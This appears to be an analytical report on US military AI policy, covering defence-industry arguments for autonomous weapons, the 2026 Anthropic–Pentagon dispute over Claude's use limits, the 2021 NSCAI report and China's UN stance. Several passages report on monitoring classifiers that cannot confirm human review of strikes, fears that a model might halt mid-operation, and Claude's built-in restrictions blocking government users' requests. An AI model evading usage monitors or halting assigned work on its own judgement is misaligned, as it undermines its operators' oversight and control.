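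A benchmark for a drone might contain 10,000 images of tanks, decoys, buses and ambulances. A computer could check each new version of the drone's software overnight, and testers would fly only the versions that passed. Engineers could add new enemy decoys to the collection as they appeared. They would need to keep some images secret from the companies, which might otherwise train their software to pass the test without making it work better in combat. The benchmark would suit nightly retraining much better than a three-month trial of every version, though the Pentagon would still need full trials for major changes and for swarms.

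GAO has also asked Congress to consider whether the law should require the test office to oversee the fast-track programmes, and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data so that testers can still use the data if it loses a contractor. GAO's December 2025 report made 13 recommendations for modernising weapons tests. According to the Office of Senator Warren, the Pentagon and the armed services had not addressed any of them as of August 2026.

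## What do defence-technology companies and investors argue, and what do they stand to gain?

Hegseth called military AI a race in a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, which launches satellites for the Pentagon. Executives and investors in the arms industry had made similar arguments for years. They disagree about how much control people should have over weapons, and their evidence about China mostly concerns its factories and intentions rather than weapons that choose their own targets.

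### Founders and investors

Palmer Luckey, Anduril's co-founder, is probably the best-known critic of limits on autonomous weapons. In a TED talk on 8 April 2025, he argued that there would be "no moral high ground" if Western countries held back on autonomous systems, according to Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*. He opened the talk with an imaginary Chinese invasion of Taiwan and pointed to China's huge lead in shipbuilding. That is a good reason to build more weapons, but it has no bearing on whether a person or a machine should pick their targets. In December 2025 he told Fox News Sunday that there is no moral high ground in using inferior technology, TechRadar reports.

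Luckey's most memorable argument doesn't depend on China. In TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky*, he compares smart weapons with a land mine that can't tell a school bus from Russian armour. Mines already kill without anyone's approval, and a mine with good sensors might spare the bus, but so might a drone whose operator looks before attacking. To argue against human approval, Luckey would have to show that the software judges better than the operator, or that the operator can't reach the weapon in time.

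Trae Stephens, another Anduril founder, told the journalist Kara Swisher in 2023 that an accountable person should be in the loop for any decision that could involve lethal force. TechCrunch, a technology news site, asked Anduril in October 2024 whether he and Luckey disagreed. A spokesperson said they didn't, because Stephens meant that someone should be accountable, not that a person should always make the decision. That position is close to the Pentagon's directive, which lets a commander exercise judgment in advance.

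Brandon Tseng co-founded Shield AI, whose software flies drones without satellite navigation or a radio link. He told TechCrunch in September 2024 that nobody, including Congress, wanted an algorithm to make the final decision to kill. John Dulin of Modern Intelligence, another defence start-up, thinks the debate about keeping a human in the loop is outdated, according to Semafor.

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, made the race argument most directly. At a Hudson Institute event in 2024, he imagined that China had adopted AI weapons while Americans had to press a button for every shot. He said a politician who imposed such a rule could lose the battle. The scenario is not evidence about Chinese weapons, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a button press for every shot. Lonsdale's objection would apply better to Senator Schiff's bill, depending on what counts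 as a commander's final say.

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told *The New York Times* in August 2024 that the United States would very likely end up fighting China, Russia and Iran at once. He wanted the country to press ahead with autonomous weapons because its adversaries would do so with fewer moral scruples. His reasoning relies on premise 4, that China wouldn't observe an equivalent limit, but he supported it with a judgement about China's morals rather than an example of its conduct. PLA writers have published concerns about AI that can't distinguish civilians from combatants, though we can't infer from this what China's leaders would do.

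The investor Marc Andreessen argued more broadly in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that Chinese dominance of AI was the greatest risk of all. He cited the Chinese Communist Party's plans to use AI to control people at home and spread that model abroad. Those plans are a reason to fear Chinese surveillance, but they don't show that Chinese autonomous weapons can find their targets.

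Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who chaired the US commission on AI, has promoted military drones but warned against an all-out race in AI. His case for drones rests largely on evidence from Ukraine, where his own company supplies them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with two others, warns that an American rush to superintelligence could provoke China into sabotage.

### Contracts, holdings and posts

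All of these men would gain if the Pentagon bought more autonomous systems, though not equally from looser rules.

| Person | Financial interest |
|---|---|
| Palmer Luckey | Anduril, which sells drones and the software that runs them |
| Trae Stephens | Anduril, and Founders Fund, which led its $2.5 billion funding round in 2025 |
| Brandon Tseng | Shield AI, which sells drones and autonomous flight software |
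| Joe Lonsdale | 8VC, which has invested in Anduril and in Saronic, a maker of uncrewed boats |
| Alex Karp | Palantir, which signed an Army agreement in 2025 worth up to $10 billion over ten years |
| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Anduril and Shield AI |
| Eric Schmidt | A company that makes drones for Ukraine |

Some have also had roles in government. Stephens worked on defence for Trump's transition team after the 2016 election. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), citing The Intercept, reports that on 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the new Autonomous Warfare Command and a study called Project Meridian, led by Luckey, Elon Musk and the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich. Luckey can therefore advise the department that buys his products. The Intercept also quoted former defence officials who thought the plans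 were open to waste and abuse.

Having a financial interest doesn't make their arguments wrong. Luckey may have founded a weapons company because he was already worried about China, and drone makers know things about drones that senators don't. But a drone maker would probably warn about China however large the danger was, so the warning by itself is weak evidence. The shipbuilding figures are better evidence because anyone can check them.

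A company's interest also depends on what it sells. If the Pentagon wants 300,000 cheap drones that people steer, a manufacturer can profit without any change to the directive. A company that sells targeting software has more to gain from looser rules. This makes Tseng's statement a little more persuasive, because he sells autonomy and still rejected its most controversial use, although reassuring Congress also helps his business.

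### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic took the opposite side and tried to limit what the Pentagon could do with its model, Claude. According to CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, Anthropic had won a $200 million Pentagon contract the previous summer, and Claude was the only AI model of its kind on the department's classified networks, where it was available through a partnership with Palantir.

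Emil Michael, who took charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found 25 pages of restrictions in the contracts, including a ban on planning missile or bomb strikes. He began renegotiating, and in September the department insisted that the contracts allow "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's account in a court filing, cited by Bot Mutiny, the company then agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Arms Control Association reports that Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers on 9 January 2026, ordering them to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models.

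Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two remaining limits in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026). He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that they lacked the judgment of trained troops and that proper safeguards didn't exist yet.

Amodei's objection is about reliability, unlike Senator Gillibrand's moral objection that killing requires a conscience. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable. He wrote that the department didn't accept the offer. Better test results could change his position, but he gave no failure rate for Claude and didn't say how reliable a model would have to be.

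Michael said the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge its existing policies on autonomous weapons in writing. When asked why the Pentagon wouldn't promise to keep Claude from making final targeting decisions without human involvement, he told CBS News that law and Pentagon policy already barred this. The published directive does not bar it, so a promise to follow the directive would not have given Anthropic what it wanted. Anthropic also complained that the offer included legal language that let the department ignore the safeguards whenever it liked.

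### Where officials invoked China

In the same interview, Michael said the military had to be ready for "what China is doing", so it would never promise a company in writing that it wouldn't defend itself. He didn't say what China was doing. A week later, in a podcast interview reported by SecurityWeek, he described Anthropic's limits as an irrational obstacle as the Pentagon gave more autonomy to drone swarms and underwater vehicles to compete with rivals such as China. The report's wording was that those rivals "could do the same", which describes a possibility rather than an existing Chinese weapon.

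Stone reported for Reuters from a Washington technology summit on 3 March that Michael had a "holy cow" moment when he read the old contracts. Michael feared that the model might "just stop in the middle of an operation" if an operator broke the terms. These were his most alarming public remarks, but they didn't rely on a race with China, since a model that stops during a battle would be dangerous against any enemy. China came up only alongside Iran and South America, in a list of regions covered by military commands that used the software.

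By August the debate had turned to Chinese AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that China might be months away from its own cheaper versions of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, which could help it break into American communications networks. That is a hacking risk, though, and a Chinese model's ability to find software flaws is not evidence that Chinese drones can select their own targets.

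To use the race argument against Anthropic's limits, officials would need to show that the limits kept a useful capability from American forces. In February they had some reason to worry, because no other company's model was ready on the classified networks. The argument became much weaker once Anthropic's competitors accepted the Pentagon's terms. If Google will supply a model for a weapon and Anthropic won't, the United States loses only the time it takes to switch and whatever Claude can do better than Google's model. Amodei also wrote that, to his knowledge, the two limits had not slowed the armed forces' use of Claude.

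### The designation and the rest of the industry

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to give way. It refused, and that day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products while Hegseth announced that the company would be labelled a "supply chain risk", which excludes a supplier from defence work on security grounds. Amodei said the government had never before applied the label to an American company. He also pointed out that officials were calling Claude a danger after threatening to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards, which implied that Claude was essential.

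The formal letter arrived on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the letter affected only customers' use of Claude for Pentagon work. He offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the changeover. The military reportedly kept using Claude in operations in Iran.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the announcement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the department had agreed to similar restrictions, Stone reported. But according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, OpenAI's terms keep a human in the loop only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and if Hegseth loosens it further, OpenAI's restriction loosens too.

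OpenAI also planned to use classifiers, programs that monitor how customers use a model. Someone familiar with the matter told The Verge that classifiers couldn't confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack. Transformer points out that a large AI model can help a drone kill autonomously without being on board. For example, a model running in a data centre might rank targets and send the list to simpler drones.

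Google agreed to "all lawful use" in April 2026, under a contract that Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety mechanisms, whereas Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the deal because Google couldn't veto any use. Michael said Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted the Pentagon's terms. More companies later agreed to "lawful operational use", and the Pentagon announced that they shared its conviction that American leadership in AI was indispensable, according to Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

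Some companies that sell to the Pentagon objected to how it had treated Anthropic. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon and Apple wrote to express concern about using the label in a contract dispute. Amazon and Nvidia had invested in Anthropic and OpenAI competes with it, but any of them could be the next supplier to disagree with the government.

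Anthropic also had commercial interests. Michael accused it of leaking details of the talks to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over customers who dislike Trump. A reputation for caution probably does help sell Claude. But the company also risked a large contract and its business with other military suppliers, and whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon can't be judged from the company's motives.

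### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the other. As a result, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic couldn't sign new defence contracts but could go on working for other agencies.

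In her main ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. She wrote that officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" and had no real basis for believing it would sabotage its own model, according to Associated Press' *Judge* (2026).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions. The judges noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether the model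 would work when needed.

The case depended on the meaning of "supply chain risk". The 2018 law covers people who might "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile actors. The majority decided that bad intent wasn't necessary and that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as a defence against deliberate, deceptive subversion. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group, agrees with her and warns that the ruling could lead to open, ordinary licence terms being treated as a security threat.

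Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November, and there seems to have been no decision by early December. Neither court has had to decide whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or whether China is ahead.

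### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

The government's best argument is that military decisions should be made by people who answer to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. Michael told CBS News that "you can't put the rules and the policies" of the military in one company's hands. The appeals court majority agreed that balancing the risks was a job for the president and the secretary (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

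Contracts are also a clumsy way to govern how a war is fought, as Michael argued when he rejected a list of exceptions. He says Anthropic told him to call whenever he needed another exception, which the company has called "patently false". Even if he exaggerated, a commander under attack shouldn't have to call a supplier to ask for an exception.

Anthropic's best argument is that it was describing what its product could do, as a crane maker tells buyers how much a crane can lift. It had better information than the Pentagon about where Claude fails. Government lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. They meant this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but if the Pentagon can't tell what a model will do, it also has good reason to listen when the maker warns against letting the model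 control a weapon.

A contract limit still goes further than a warning, because the buyer can't decide to take the risk. But Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar argued that the Pentagon could simply stop doing business with the company if it didn't trust Claude, Axios reports. Amodei had conceded that the department was free to choose suppliers who shared its vision. On this view, a company may refuse a sale and the government may buy from someone else, but neither may punish the other. The argument works well when several companies sell good models, but less well when one has a monopoly and its terms become the country's policy.

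A supplier who refuses to sell for a certain use is also less dangerous than one who can switch off software during a battle. Anthropic says it cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the model is on classified systems. According to Bot Mutiny, the Pentagon then argued that its real concern was changes the company might make before installing a new version. That concern is reasonable, but the Pentagon could reduce the risk by testing each new version and keeping the old one until the new one passed. NSPM-11 has since required contracts to bar suppliers from disabling models without approval, which addresses the danger in battle without requiring any company to sell its AI for autonomous weapons.

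"Any lawful use" protects the public only as well as the law does. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls the American practice of regulating AI through contracts flexible but "profoundly inadequate". If Anthropic wins, the limits on autonomous weapons will vary by supplier, and the Pentagon can avoid them by choosing another supplier. If the Pentagon wins, the limits will depend mostly on its own directive, unless Congress passes the Senate committee's bill, which would bind the Pentagon regardless of whose software it used.

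## Why did the US commission on AI reject a global ban in 2021?

The US commission on AI rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons in 2021 partly because it thought China and Russia probably wouldn't keep their commitments. It cited no source for this prediction. Its other reasons depend less on China, but they are stronger arguments against a broad ban than against a narrow one. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and his company later began supplying drones to Ukraine.

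### The commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 as an independent body, according to JURIST's *US commission recommends against banning AI military weapons* (2021). Its charter required it to consider how the United States could "maintain a technological advantage" in AI, according to Klare's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (2021). Commissioners with those instructions were likely to see limits on American weapons mainly as a disadvantage.

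Robert Work, who had asked in 2016 what to do about rivals with fast but bad "Terminators", was the commission's vice chairman. The other 13 members included Amazon's next chief executive, the head of Oracle, and senior AI figures from Google and Microsoft. BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats* reports that the members approved the 750-page final report unanimously. They approved it on 1 March 2021 after two years of work, and its recommendations were not binding.

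### The case against a treaty

NSCAI's weapons chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, starts from the law of war. The commissioners concluded that armed forces can lawfully use well-designed and well-tested autonomous weapons if a human commander or operator authorises their use. Better target recognition could help soldiers tell fighters from civilians. A commander would still weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and a person would remain accountable for the result.

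The commission thought that once someone had authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon could carry out the remaining steps without a person approving each one. A weapon that spends a long time in a city might need fresh authorisation more often than one under the sea, where there are fewer civilians and fewer surprises. The commission argued that requiring approval for every step could push commanders towards unguided weapons that do more damage.

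This reasoning makes a ban unnecessary only if states actually use the weapons lawfully. The commissioners trusted the Pentagon to do so because of its legal reviews, its tests and Directive 3000.09. They found "little evidence" that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures. They then raised three main objections to a treaty:

- After years of UN talks, states still hadn't agreed on a definition. A ban might be too vague to follow, or so broad that it covered weapons the United States already relied on.
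- Nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors would need access to a weapon's code at short notice, and states wouldn't reveal it.
- Commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would mainly put pressure on countries that obey international law.

The commissioners also worried that if allies joined a ban and the United States didn't, American and allied forces would find it harder to fight together. But America's refusal to join would cause that problem as much as the treaty would, so the same concern could equally be a reason to sign.

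They didn't reject limits forever. They left open the possibility of regulating specific types of autonomous weapon once states could verify compliance.

### The evidence for "empty" promises

The commissioners did give some evidence about Russian and Chinese conduct more generally. Neither country had published anything like Directive 3000.09. Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots to fight in Syria. China was exporting armed drones with autonomous functions, including the Blowfish A3, which its maker advertised as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. The NSCAI chapter's endnote for the Blowfish cites Defense One's 2019 article on Mark Esper's speech, so this was the same advertising the press had already reported.

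An advertisement is third-grade evidence of what a drone can do, but it isn't evidence that China would break a treaty, because no treaty stopped China from selling the drone. The lack of a published policy shows that China is secretive, and Russia's robots show that Russia was willing to use unreliable equipment. The prediction of empty promises is therefore an inference, which is the lowest grade of evidence. The commissioners could have tried to support it with past treaty violations, such as the Soviet biological weapons programme, but they didn't.

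The commission did mention that China had resisted a formal strategic dialogue with the United States for nearly a decade. In unofficial talks, Chinese representatives had also hesitated to say that China would promise human control over nuclear launches. This is better evidence that China might refuse to sign a treaty than that it would sign and cheat, since a government planning to break a promise would have less reason to hesitate to make it.

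### What the commission wanted in place of a ban

The commission wanted Washington to state publicly that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. It admitted that nobody could verify these pledges but thought they "could still be stabilizing". This seems inconsistent with its rejection of a treaty banning autonomous weapons partly because nobody could verify compliance.

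The commissioners called the nuclear problem "a classic prisoner's dilemma", but they described something closer to a Stag Hunt. They reasoned that a country would have less incentive to automate its nuclear launches if it was confident that others weren't automating theirs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it would want to automate no matter what others did. This could justify treating nuclear launches differently from autonomous weapons, since a country gains little by letting a machine start a nuclear war, whereas a secret fleet of autonomous drones might win a battle. But then the main objection to a treaty on autonomous weapons is that countries would be tempted to cheat, and a lack of verification alone doesn't make a promise worthless.

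For other weapons, the commission proposed talks with Russia and China about how AI could make a crisis worse. The talks might lead to rules on how autonomous systems behave near each other, in an agreement similar to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The countries could also build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems to stop them from escalating a conflict in certain situations without human approval.

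The commission wanted the United States and its allies to develop standards for designing, testing and using autonomous weapons. It also wanted research on verification. For example, a weapon might keep records that can't be forged, which inspectors could check if they suspected a violation. It also recommended research on ways to stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming these weapons. It suggested the United States might share such methods with Russia and China, as it had shared nuclear-weapon locks with the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

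Arms control experts influenced parts of the commission's final report. Klare reports that a group of them met representatives of the commission in November 2020 and argued for tripwires, human control over nuclear decisions, and talks with Russia and China. The report included all three ideas in some form.

Three research and advocacy groups, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, asked in *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) for an order requiring the State Department to assess the consequences of international rules, including a possible ban. The weapons chapter of the commission's report does not recommend such a study.

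### Would autonomy save civilians?

Work replied to the commissioners' critics that autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes than people do in battle, and called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis", as Dastin and Dave (2021) reported in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*. He also said the weapons "will not be indiscriminate unless we design them that way", according to CounterPunch.

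The chapter supports this with a 2018 study by Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation. Lewis found that mistaken identification caused about half of the incidents in which American forces killed or injured civilians in Afghanistan, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But the study measured people's mistakes and doesn't show that a machine choosing its own targets would make fewer.

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban, points out another gap in the argument. It assumes that armies would use autonomous weapons much as they use remotely piloted drones. Suppose an army causes 100 civilian-casualty incidents a year, 50 of them because it misidentified targets. If software prevented 40% of those mistakes, 80 incidents would remain. But if the weapons were so cheap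 and convenient that the army attacked 50% more often, the total would rise to 120.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in war, objected that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when or where. According to Just Security, the ICRC holds that there may be a moral imperative to rule out autonomous weapons that target people. Its proposed limits would still let AI help soldiers choose targets. If better recognition software prevents mistakes, an army could get much of the benefit by having the software warn a person before an attack.

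Work was right to call his claim a hypothesis. Testing it requires research and trials, so it is a good argument against banning the development of these weapons, but a weaker one against banning their use before the results are known.

### Arms races, definitions and inspections

Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said that the commission's emphasis on the need to compete with China and Russia "only serves to encourage arms races", Dastin and Dave reported. The campaign's spokesman, Noel Sharkey, told the BBC that the report was "shocking and frightening" and predicted grave violations of international law. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control complained that the commission was full of technology companies seeking defence money, according to TNW's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021). The members served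 in a personal capacity, but many of their employers had bid for government AI contracts.

Andrew Moore, the commissioner from Google, replied that the United States should develop technology that preserves Western values but be "prepared for a world in which not everyone is doing that" (quoted in Vumetric's *AI Panel Urges US to Boost Tech Skills Amid China's Rise*, 2021). His remark is a reason to prepare defences, but it doesn't show whether a treaty could make that world less likely.

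The critics had a good answer on definitions. Just Security notes that the United States and the ICRC already understand "autonomous weapons" in much the same way. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic, IHRC (2021), proposed a treaty covering every weapon that picks targets using its sensors. That definition is clear, but it includes ships' defensive guns, and the commission worried about definitions that broad. The proposal deals with this by allowing some weapons under "meaningful human control", but the disagreement then becomes about what that phrase means.

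In Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell conceded that a treaty nobody can verify or enforce may not serve American interests if others won't comply. He also called inspecting software "a non-starter", because an engineer can easily change it afterwards. He suggested inspecting hardware instead. A weapon's firing circuit could have no connection to its onboard computer, so that only a remote signal could fire it. Inspectors could also compare the number of weapons with the number of control stations, since a country with millions of drones and five stations can't intend people to approve each attack.

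These checks aren't complete. As Russell admitted, a country could put a computer in the control station and let it send the signal. But this would be slower and easier to jam, so the country would lose some of the advantage of cheating.

Russell has also discussed a compromise that would ban only small weapons designed to kill people. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 similarly banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Inspectors can weigh a drone without reading its code, and the major powers could keep their autonomous submarines and tanks. Russell would prefer a total ban because he expects manufacturers to push against a size limit and a black market to develop. Still, the compromise avoids many of the commission's objections about definitions and verification.

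### If China complied

The commission's reasons depend on China to different degrees.

| Reason for rejecting a ban | If China kept the ban |
|---|---|
| Armies can use the weapons lawfully | Still stands, although states sometimes give up lawful weapons |
| The weapons may harm fewer civilians | Still stands if tests confirm it |
| States have no agreed definition | Still stands until they agree on one |
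| A ban could divide allies | Depends on whether the United States joins |
| Nobody could verify compliance | Still a problem, because Washington couldn't be sure China was complying |
| China's promises would be empty | Fails |
| A ban would restrain only law-abiding countries | Fails for China, though Russia might still cheat |

In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, political scientist Robert Trager gives another reason to doubt a ban, which applies even if China doesn't cheat. He argues that major powers rarely give up important military technology when they have no substitute for it, and he expects autonomous weapons eventually to do things that nothing else can. Around Taiwan, for example, China could obey a ban and still jam the radio links of American drones. Trager thinks efforts to stop the weapons from spreading have a better chance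 than an outright ban.

So the commission could have opposed a ban without predicting that China would cheat. The ban it rejected covered all "AI-enabled and autonomous weapon systems", which could include a large part of a modern arsenal. But its arguments about lawful use and existing American weapons are much weaker against a treaty that bans only autonomous weapons that target people. The chapter doesn't discuss that option.

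### Later American policy

According to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, Congress put 19 of the commission's recommendations, on subjects such as recruitment and research funding, into the 2021 defence act. The commission's effect on treaty policy is harder to trace, because the government already opposed a ban and the commission stated its support for that policy. A US government paper had also argued in 2018 that automated targeting could protect civilians.

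The United States continued to prefer standards over a treaty. In 2021 it called for a "non-binding code of conduct" at the UN, Russell writes. That August, Human Rights Watch listed the United States, Russia and Israel as the most notable states that considered new international law premature. In February 2023 the State Department promoted a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI that closely resembles the standards the commission had wanted. Wareham called such declarations "flawed" and asked the United States to help negotiate a treaty, Gizmodo reported.

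American officials also took up the nuclear proposal. In May 2024, State Department official Paul Dean urged China and Russia to match America's commitment to human control, according to New Straits Times' *Declare only humans, not AI, can deploy nuclear weapons* (2024). Presidents Biden and Xi later agreed publicly that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as the John Quincy Adams Society (2025) notes.

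Trump repeated the commission's doubts about rivals' safeguards more bluntly in his June 2026 memorandum, stating as fact that competitors had little regard for human oversight.

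## Is China the obstacle to a binding treaty at the UN?

The US National Security Commission on AI predicted in 2021 that Chinese promises about autonomous weapons would be empty. China hasn't yet had to make a binding promise, because the UN talks have never become treaty negotiations. According to the public record, the United States and Russia are much more responsible for this than China. China has favoured a ban since 2018, but its proposed ban is so narrow that it might not cover any weapon an army would want.

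### A ban on use only

In April 2018 Chinese diplomats told the UN expert group in Geneva that they wanted a new CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. They stressed that the ban would cover only use, so states could go on developing the weapons.

Under such a ban, China could build 10,000 drones that hunt tanks by themselves, train with them and store them across the strait from Taiwan. It would break the treaty only when it launched one at an enemy. American planners would still have to prepare for those drones, and the United States could stockpile its own, so the ban wouldn't stop an arms race. At most, it would make both sides more reluctant to use what they had built.

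The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which China has cited as a model, is a precedent for this kind of limit because it bans using and transferring the weapons but not developing them. However, armies had little need for blinding lasers, whereas a drone that keeps working when jammed could help win a war.

The analyst Elsa Kania pointed out at the time that China's air force had published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day as the announcement. The contest was consistent with a ban that covered only use, and it suggests that China didn't expect the ban to hinder its research.

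### Five criteria for an unacceptable weapon

In 2022 China gave the expert group a working paper that divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It listed five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

- It carries a payload that can kill.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
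- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

An acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, but people must always control it, be able to suspend it at any time, and be able to use it in line with the laws of war.

The wording is loose, but it most naturally means that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. Very few would.

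| Weapon | Can kill | No human control | Nobody can stop it | Kills regardless of target | Learns by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's defensive gun with a supervisor | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Drone hunting tanks with no radio link | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same drone, retraining itself in flight | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary land mine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

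To have all five, a weapon would need to attack anyone it met, teach itself new ways of doing so and have no off switch. Armies have little reason to buy one, since it would attack their own soldiers too. A manufacturer could also take almost any weapon out of the prohibited category by adding an off switch.

China's paper doesn't settle whether a drone that finds and attacks tanks without a radio link is acceptable. The drone doesn't fit the paper's "unacceptable" category, because it looks only for tanks, or its "acceptable" category, because nobody can suspend it while it is out of contact. The argument in Washington is largely about this kind of weapon.

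This matters for premise 4 of the race argument, that China wouldn't observe an equivalent limit. China would probably obey a ban based on its own five criteria, because it would give up nothing. The United States could obey such a ban too. The paper doesn't establish whether China would accept a limit that required it to give something up.

### What other states want

The United States has changed its reasons for opposing a binding treaty. In November 2023 an American diplomat told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that "the time is not right" to negotiate one, according to the UN's official record, *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023). She said states first had to clarify how the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and she recommended draft articles on the subject by the United States and six other countries.

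By September 2026 the expert group had done much of this work by agreeing on a set of "elements". 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the American response. In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States argued that a non-binding document would be best because states could revise it easily as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States had earlier held that it was too soon for new legal limits, but it now argued that nobody had shown a need for them. It also said that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians.

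Russia opposes a binding treaty more bluntly. In 2023 its delegate rejected any legally binding instrument and any moratorium on developing or using autonomous weapons. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) says that existing international law fully covers these weapons and doesn't need modernising. It also says they can be more effective than human operators and make fewer errors, a humanitarian argument similar to the one the United States makes.

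India has called a binding treaty premature. It voted against the 2023 resolution in committee and abstained on the next one.

Most other governments want a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign group, counts 130 supporters and about a dozen opponents (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those that people can't adequately understand, predict or control. The ICRC wants similar prohibitions and limits on other autonomous weapons.

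These proposals go much further than China's. They would outlaw a small drone that seeks out and attacks people, even if it had an off switch and never learned anything new. China and the treaty's supporters both talk about a ban, but they could negotiate for years before agreeing on a weapon to prohibit.

### The General Assembly votes

The General Assembly decides by majority, so a state that opposes a resolution can't block it alone and has to show its position. The Assembly has considered a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes again in December. The counts below give votes for, votes against and abstentions.

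| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Abstained | For | Against |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Abstained | For | Against |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Due in December | Abstained | Against | Against |

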